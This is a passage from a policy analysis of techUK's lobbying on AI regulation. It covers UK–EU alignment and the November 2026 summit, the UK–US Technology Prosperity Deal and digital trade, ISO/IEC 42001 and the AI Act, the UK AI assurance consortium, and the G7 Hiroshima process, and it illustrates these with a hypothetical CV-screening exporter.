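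Opponents of alignment fear that closer ties with the EU would bring the AI Act into the UK anyway. The Prosperity Institute's *A road to nowhere* argues that the EU demands adherence to its rules in return for easier trade, and that these demands are expanding to AI. It cites as a benefit of leaving the EU the more than £30 billion of investment in British AI and digital technology that Microsoft, Nvidia, Google and others announced in 2025. However, the announcements do not show that the companies chose the UK because of its AI rules. The argument is more persuasive for companies that sell only in the UK, since alignment would add to their duties without bringing them new customers.

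These critics would accept some agreements with the EU. The Prosperity Institute's *Rejoining the EU by stealth won't fix our economy* recommends targeted mutual recognition while UK rules continue to diverge, and City AM's *Realignment with the EU is a £15bn betrayal* also prefers mutual recognition to dynamic alignment. Their position on this point is close to techUK's and faces the same problem. The Prosperity Institute complains that the EU refused to recognise British professional qualifications unless the UK accepted monitoring and alignment.

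Supporters of alignment reply that UK rules diverge from those of its largest market even when the UK does nothing. UK in a Changing Europe calls this "passive divergence", in which the EU passes new laws, the UK does not copy them, and new trade barriers appear. The AI Act is a good example. A Frontier Economics study commissioned by Best for Britain, which campaigns for closer ties with the EU, found that greater alignment could increase the UK economy by 1.7% to 2.2%. That figure covers regulation in general, so it does not show whether aligning on AI would be worthwhile.

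techUK's proposals sit between these camps, since recognition and joint testing would leave each side's law in place. They would still need political support in the UK. At the September launch, a senior Commission official said that the UK government must persuade voters of the benefits of closer technology ties, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK must convince voters of benefit of closer European tech ties*.

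### The summit of November 2026

Both governments were under pressure to produce results at their second summit. In June a House of Commons committee had described progress since the first as "underwhelming", and the government responded to this criticism in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *UK-EU relations a decade on* (2026).

Andy Burnham, Starmer's successor as prime minister, met EU leaders in Brussels on 20 November. Edwicker (2026) reports in *FAQ*, a summary for Best for Britain, that they agreed to strengthen cooperation on AI and intend to launch a Digital Partnership early in 2027. Shepherd (2026) reports in *UK-EU 'digital partnership' proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders* that the partnership could cover AI safety, quantum computing and digital wallets, but that the two sides have not yet settled how it will work. The leaders also committed in their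 joint statement to "safeguarding our regulatory autonomy".

| What techUK asked for | Position after the summit |
|---|---|
| A formal UK–EU Digital Partnership | Planned for early 2027 |
| An AI assurance partnership between AISI and the EU AI Office | Not announced, though the Digital Partnership may cover AI safety |
| Mutual recognition of comparable AI requirements | Not announced |
| Trusted status for UK providers under CADA | Not announced, and CADA is still a proposal |
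| Technical criteria in CADA instead of nationality | Undecided, because the European Parliament and the Council have yet to agree the law |

techUK therefore got the partnership it had asked for in May, but not the specific arrangements it proposed in September and November. It is impossible to tell how much its lobbying contributed. The two governments had been working towards a digital partnership since July 2025, and ministers and other organisations had called for closer cooperation too.

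The same summit produced a much more concrete agreement on food. The UK will follow EU food rules as they change, and in return British exporters will no longer need export health certificates. The leaders made no comparable exchange on AI. Whatever the Digital Partnership contains, a UK company that sells CV-screening software in Germany must still prepare for the AI Act's high-risk duties, which take effect in December 2027.

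## UK–US cooperation, international standards and the G7 and OECD

techUK has asked the US for something different from what it has asked the EU for. It wants the EU to recognise UK requirements on AI as comparable with its own. With the US, it wants a binding trade agreement that would stop either government from putting up barriers to digital services. Its partner in this is the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), an American trade association that represents many of the world's largest technology companies.

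### The joint statements with ITI

In June 2023 the UK and US governments announced the Atlantic Declaration, a set of plans for economic cooperation. That November, techUK and ITI published a paper on how to turn it into practical measures. According to a summary by techUK (2023), they wanted interoperable AI regulations in the two countries and trade talks that would lead to "rules-based commitments". They also suggested that the US treat UK companies as a "domestic source" under the Defense Production Act, which the US government uses to secure supplies for national security.

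The associations made more specific requests in May 2025, after the two governments announced a trade deal. In a joint statement published by techUK (2025), they called for a "binding, high-standard digital trade agreement". It would ban customs duties on electronic transmissions and laws that force companies to store data in a particular country. It would also prevent each country from discriminating against the other's digital services, including those that use AI.

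Four months later, the UK and US governments were preparing a technology pact before President Trump's state visit to the UK. In *Joint statement*, Oxman and David (2025), the heads of ITI and techUK, supported the pact but urged both governments not to lose sight of the "crown jewel", a comprehensive digital trade agreement, which would give companies the certainty they need for long-term investment.

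### What "regulatory interoperability" means in these texts

In May 2025 techUK and ITI asked the UK and US to keep their digital rules "risk-based, proportionate and targeted" and to cooperate more closely on AI. They expected this to make rules more predictable and compliance cheaper. They used the term "regulatory interoperability" more loosely than usual. It normally means that work done for one country also counts in another, but they did not ask either country's authorities to accept documents from the other.

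Suppose the UK company that sells CV-screening software wins a customer in Chicago. Under the techUK–ITI statement, British and American officials would compare their approaches and might avoid writing rules that conflict. But the statement asks for mutual recognition only of cybersecurity certificates, so American authorities would not have to accept the company's risk file or any other kind of certificate. A cybersecurity certificate could show the employer in Chicago that the software is secure, but not that it ranks applicants fairly.

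The request is probably weaker than the one to the EU because neither the UK nor the US has a national AI law that requires certificates, so there is less to recognise. Companies therefore gain more from preventing new barriers than from removing existing ones.

### The Technology Prosperity Deal

The state visit produced the Technology Prosperity Deal, a memorandum of understanding on AI, quantum technology and civil nuclear power. It commits the two governments to work together on "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks", according to Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption*. But the law firm Hogan Lovells points out in *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025) that the deal doesn't oblige either government to change its laws or trade rules.

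techUK published *UK-US Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025) on the day the memorandum came out. It told members they might gain access to American computing power and data, and that joint work on standards might make it easier to sell in the US. It also cautioned that many details were still undefined, including which projects would go ahead, how much money they would get, who would lead them and how easily companies could take part.

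Kirkwood (2026) writes in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* that the Tech Prosperity Deal "almost immediately" fell through because the governments disagreed about food standards, online safety rules and digital taxes. Downing Street insisted that it was still in "active conversations" with the US, according to ITPro's *UK's 'Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground*. Talks had restarted by February 2026, but the disputes over tax and online safety remained.

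In June techUK took nine companies and organisations to Washington, including the London Stock Exchange Group, the identity verification company iProov and the AI infrastructure company Nscale. They discussed international AI governance at the State Department, AI exports at the Commerce Department, and digital trade with the US Trade Representative. Nine months after the governments published the deal, techUK (2026) described them as still "developing" it. Its account of the trip lists meetings and common themes but no new commitment on AI rules.

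By late October, Kirkwood considered the deal only partly revived and its future uncertain. Companies had also abandoned some of the investments announced alongside it. The two governments have made more progress on two narrower projects, though neither would make it easier for a company to sell office software in America. In September they announced a defence partnership on AI and autonomous systems, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026), and prepared to sign agreements on fusion energy that include work on AI, according to DESNZ's *UK and US fusion strike partnership to accelerate clean energy* (2026).

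Even a fully revived deal would not be the agreement that techUK and ITI want. CCIA, another American industry body, says in its *Written Evidence UK trade with the US* (2026) that the deal encourages collaboration but lacks the binding rules of a normal agreement on trade in services.

### Could US terms limit the UK's freedom to regulate?

Kirkwood is most concerned that the UK will give up powers over technology companies in return for closer ties with Washington. Her main example is the Digital Services Tax, a 2% charge on the UK revenues of search engines, social media and online marketplaces. It applies only to companies with over £500 million in global revenue from these services and over £25 million from UK users. The US says the tax discriminates against American companies, and has threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce such taxes. In August 2026 the UK government said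 it was willing to discuss the tax, but reportedly wanted to keep it until there was a global replacement.

PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026) reported that, days before Andy Burnham became prime minister, British diplomats tried to reassure the Trump administration that he would not target American technology companies. The campaign group Global Justice Now told ITPro that Trump expects trading partners to give up their "democratic right to regulate and tax" US companies.

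It is harder to show that American pressure has changed UK policy on AI itself. Hersey (2025), in *Where now for UK AI regulation*, argued that the US clearly expected the UK to move closer to its deregulatory approach, but that the UK was in no rush to regulate AI anyway.

A binding agreement of the kind techUK and ITI propose would be a firmer constraint. In *The Digital Trade Data Heist*, Rangel, Vipra and Wallach (2026) find that digital trade rules modelled on the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement restrict governments' power to control data transfers or require local storage. If the UK accepted such rules without exceptions, it could not later require health apps to keep patients' records in the country.

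A ban on discrimination could also affect a future AI law. If Parliament regulated only the developers of the largest models, which are mostly American companies, the US could object on the same grounds as it objects to the Digital Services Tax, even if the law did not mention nationality.

techUK and ITI did not ask the UK to repeal the tax or its online safety law in their 2025 statements, and they accepted that AI needs risk-based rules. Their case for a binding agreement is that companies invest more when they know that market access won't change with the next government. But an agreement provides that certainty by restricting what the next government can do, so a great deal depends on its exceptions, and neither statement proposes any. CCIA comes closer to an answer in its evidence. It suggests that the UK promise not to restrict US commerce "unreasonably or unjustifiably" through its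 competition rules, and argues that this would not unduly limit the competition regulator. The two governments could still disagree about what is unreasonable.

### The case for international standards

Technical standards can also reduce duplicated work for companies, even without a trade agreement. A company can follow one international standard and show the same evidence of compliance to customers and authorities in several countries.

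techUK has made this case mainly through TECH7, a group of technology associations from the G7 countries and the EU. techUK started the group in 2021, according to techUK's *TECH7 2026 Joint Statement* (2026). Its members also include ITI and DIGITALEUROPE, so its texts are compromises that techUK has signed, and may not match what it would write alone. In a statement to G7 ministers, TECH7 (2024) said that governments should base national AI rules on international standards where these exist. The group returned to the subject in TECH7's *Enabling Trust, Innovation, and Prosperity in the Digital Age* (2025), which calls for voluntary AI frameworks that rest on standards and work across borders. In their May 2025 statement, techUK and ITI also proposed a UK–US dialogue to coordinate the two countries' work in international standards bodies.

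International standards help partly by giving regulators shared definitions. Two regulators might both require a recruitment tool to be tested for bias but disagree about which groups to compare or how large a gap matters. If both adopted the definitions in one standard, a supplier could run a single test for both.

The savings from this are hard to estimate. techUK's *Evolving Digital Regulation for Growth and Innovation* (2025) cites a government estimate that complying with regulation could cost UK businesses as much as 3–4% of GDP, or around £70 billion a year. That figure covers all regulation, and duplicated AI paperwork can be only a small part of it.

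The UK government largely agrees with techUK about standards. The government's digital standards strategy, *Shaping Tomorrow* (2026), describes standards as a more flexible alternative to regulation that also helps companies enter foreign markets. As an example of how British policy can spread through standards, the strategy cites the UK's code of practice for the cyber security of AI, which the European standards body ETSI drew on for its standard EN 304 223. A British company that already follows the code should find the European standard familiar.

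One weakness of standards as a basis for law is that industry writes most of them. A large developer can pay an engineer to sit on a committee for years, while a company with 20 staff usually can't. The government's strategy promises grants, secondments and mentoring to widen participation. Some questions are political as well as technical. Engineers can agree on how to measure the gap between men's and women's scores, but elected legislators should decide how large a gap the law allows.

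### ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act

The best-known international standard for AI governance is ISO/IEC 42001, which the standards bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and checks an organisation uses to control its use or development of AI. Outside auditors can certify that a company meets these requirements.

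techUK and the standards body BSI held a panel on assurance and standards at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Speakers described ISO/IEC 42001 as a growing expectation among customers, especially in financial services, according to techUK's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). They also discussed treating "assurance and evidence as a product", so that a supplier prepares proof of responsible practice in advance and offers it with the software. Two of the organisations on the panel, BSI and Holistic AI, sell services in this field and would gain if customers came to expect such proof.

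An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might well help the CV-screening company win a contract with a bank in Leeds or Chicago, but in Germany it would not give the company a presumption of compliance with the AI Act. Only harmonised standards do that, and the Commission requests them from European bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC. ISO and IEC wrote ISO/IEC 42001 for organisations worldwide.

The standard also covers different ground from the Act. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines how an organisation manages AI, while the AI Act's high-risk duties apply to each product. A company could have excellent procedures and still sell a tool that marks down people who took career breaks. For the CV-screening company, the overlap would look roughly like this:

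| AI Act duty | What the company could reuse from ISO/IEC 42001 | What it would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Its method for assessing risks and effects on people | Apply the method to this product and reduce the risks to applicants' health, safety and rights |
| Data governance | Its procedures for checking data quality | Show that it examined this product's training data for bias |
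| Technical documentation | Existing records of design and testing | Complete the file in the form the Act requires |
| Human oversight | Its allocation of responsibilities | Build controls that let a recruiter understand and overrule a ranking |
| Conformity assessment, CE mark and registration | Little beyond supporting evidence | All of it |

The certificate would therefore save some work but would not establish that the product is legal. If a German authority asked for proof, the company would have to show how the product meets each requirement.

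CEN and CENELEC can adopt ISO and IEC standards as European ones under agreements with those bodies, and the Commission can then cite a standard if it covers the Act's requirements. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade also requires members to base technical regulations on international standards, except where a standard would not achieve a legitimate aim. The EU can argue that this exception applies to a general management standard because it doesn't do enough to protect people's rights.

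The UK still has some influence over European standards despite Brexit. BSI remains a member of CEN and CENELEC, as well as of ISO and IEC, so British experts can help draft the European standards. However, under EU law, only national bodies from the EU and the European Economic Area can make the final decisions on standards that the Commission has requested.

### The UK's AI assurance consortium

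A standard is useful as evidence only if customers trust the people who check compliance with it. In September 2025 the UK's technology department, DSIT, published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, which sets out plans to support independent checking. DSIT counted 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market and valued their contribution to the economy at about £1 billion in 2024. It thinks this could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption come down. That would take growth of about 30% a year for eleven years, so it is better to treat the figure as an ambition.

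The roadmap led to a consortium, launched in June 2026 and chaired by BCS, the professional body for IT. techUK leads the consortium's industry advisory group. It lists three tasks for the consortium's first year: a voluntary code of ethics for people who assess AI, a description of the skills they need, and an account of the information they need from clients. These would prepare for a professional certification scheme, probably starting with AI auditors.

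The scheme would certify auditors, not AI products. A UK employer could have more confidence in an audit of its CV-screening software, but the audit would have no special status under the AI Act. The scheme might matter more if the UK and the EU agreed to recognise each other's testing bodies, because the UK would then have to show that its assessors were competent.

techUK says it wants assurance to be more than a "compliance checkbox", and reports that investors, insurers and procurement teams increasingly ask for it. For its members this has costs as well as benefits. Those that sell audits gain customers, while a small developer may have to pay for an audit that no law requires because its buyers insist on one.

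### The G7, the OECD and the AI summits

The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a reporting framework through which companies can publish how they apply the code.

TECH7 has supported the Hiroshima process and sought a larger role for it over time. In 2024 it called the process a "significant first step" and asked the G7 to agree on terms such as "advanced AI systems" and on how to set risk thresholds. It also wanted governments to design the next stages with industry and, in a brief mention, to keep working with the OECD. In 2025 it proposed a G7 group to coordinate AI regulation, and "certification pathways" for high-impact advanced systems. By May 2026 it wanted the process to be the "primary multilateral framework" for making AI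 rules interoperable, arguing that AI cannot spread widely while countries have conflicting rules on liability, transparency and conformity assessment (TECH7, 2026).

G7 digital ministers met the next day. Their priorities included more work on the Hiroshima process with the OECD and common regulatory frameworks among G7 countries, according to *techUK joins TECH7 Summit in Paris to launch joint statement* (Breare, 2026). Breare, a policy manager at techUK, welcomed the overlap with TECH7's requests. But these are priorities for future work and don't require any G7 country to change its law.

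The code would do little for the CV-screening company, which buys access to an advanced model rather than developing one. The company might benefit if the model's developer published more about its testing. It would benefit more directly from a G7 agreement on conformity assessment, but that would require the EU to accept evidence from outside its own system, which it has been reluctant to do even for ordinary manufactured goods.

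American policy is a further obstacle. At the New Delhi summit, more than 80 countries, including the UK, endorsed a declaration on sharing the benefits of AI, but it had no binding means of enforcement. The White House official Michael Kratsios said at the summit that the US totally rejects global governance of AI. techUK (2026) concluded that governance is splitting into American, European and Global South blocs, and advised UK companies to engage with all three. *India AI Impact Summit* (2026), techUK's update for the final day, reports that speakers on its own governance panel favoured practical cooperation through interoperable standards over more high-level principles. Companies can adopt a standard without waiting for governments to agree, but a small exporter would still have to find out what else each bloc requires.
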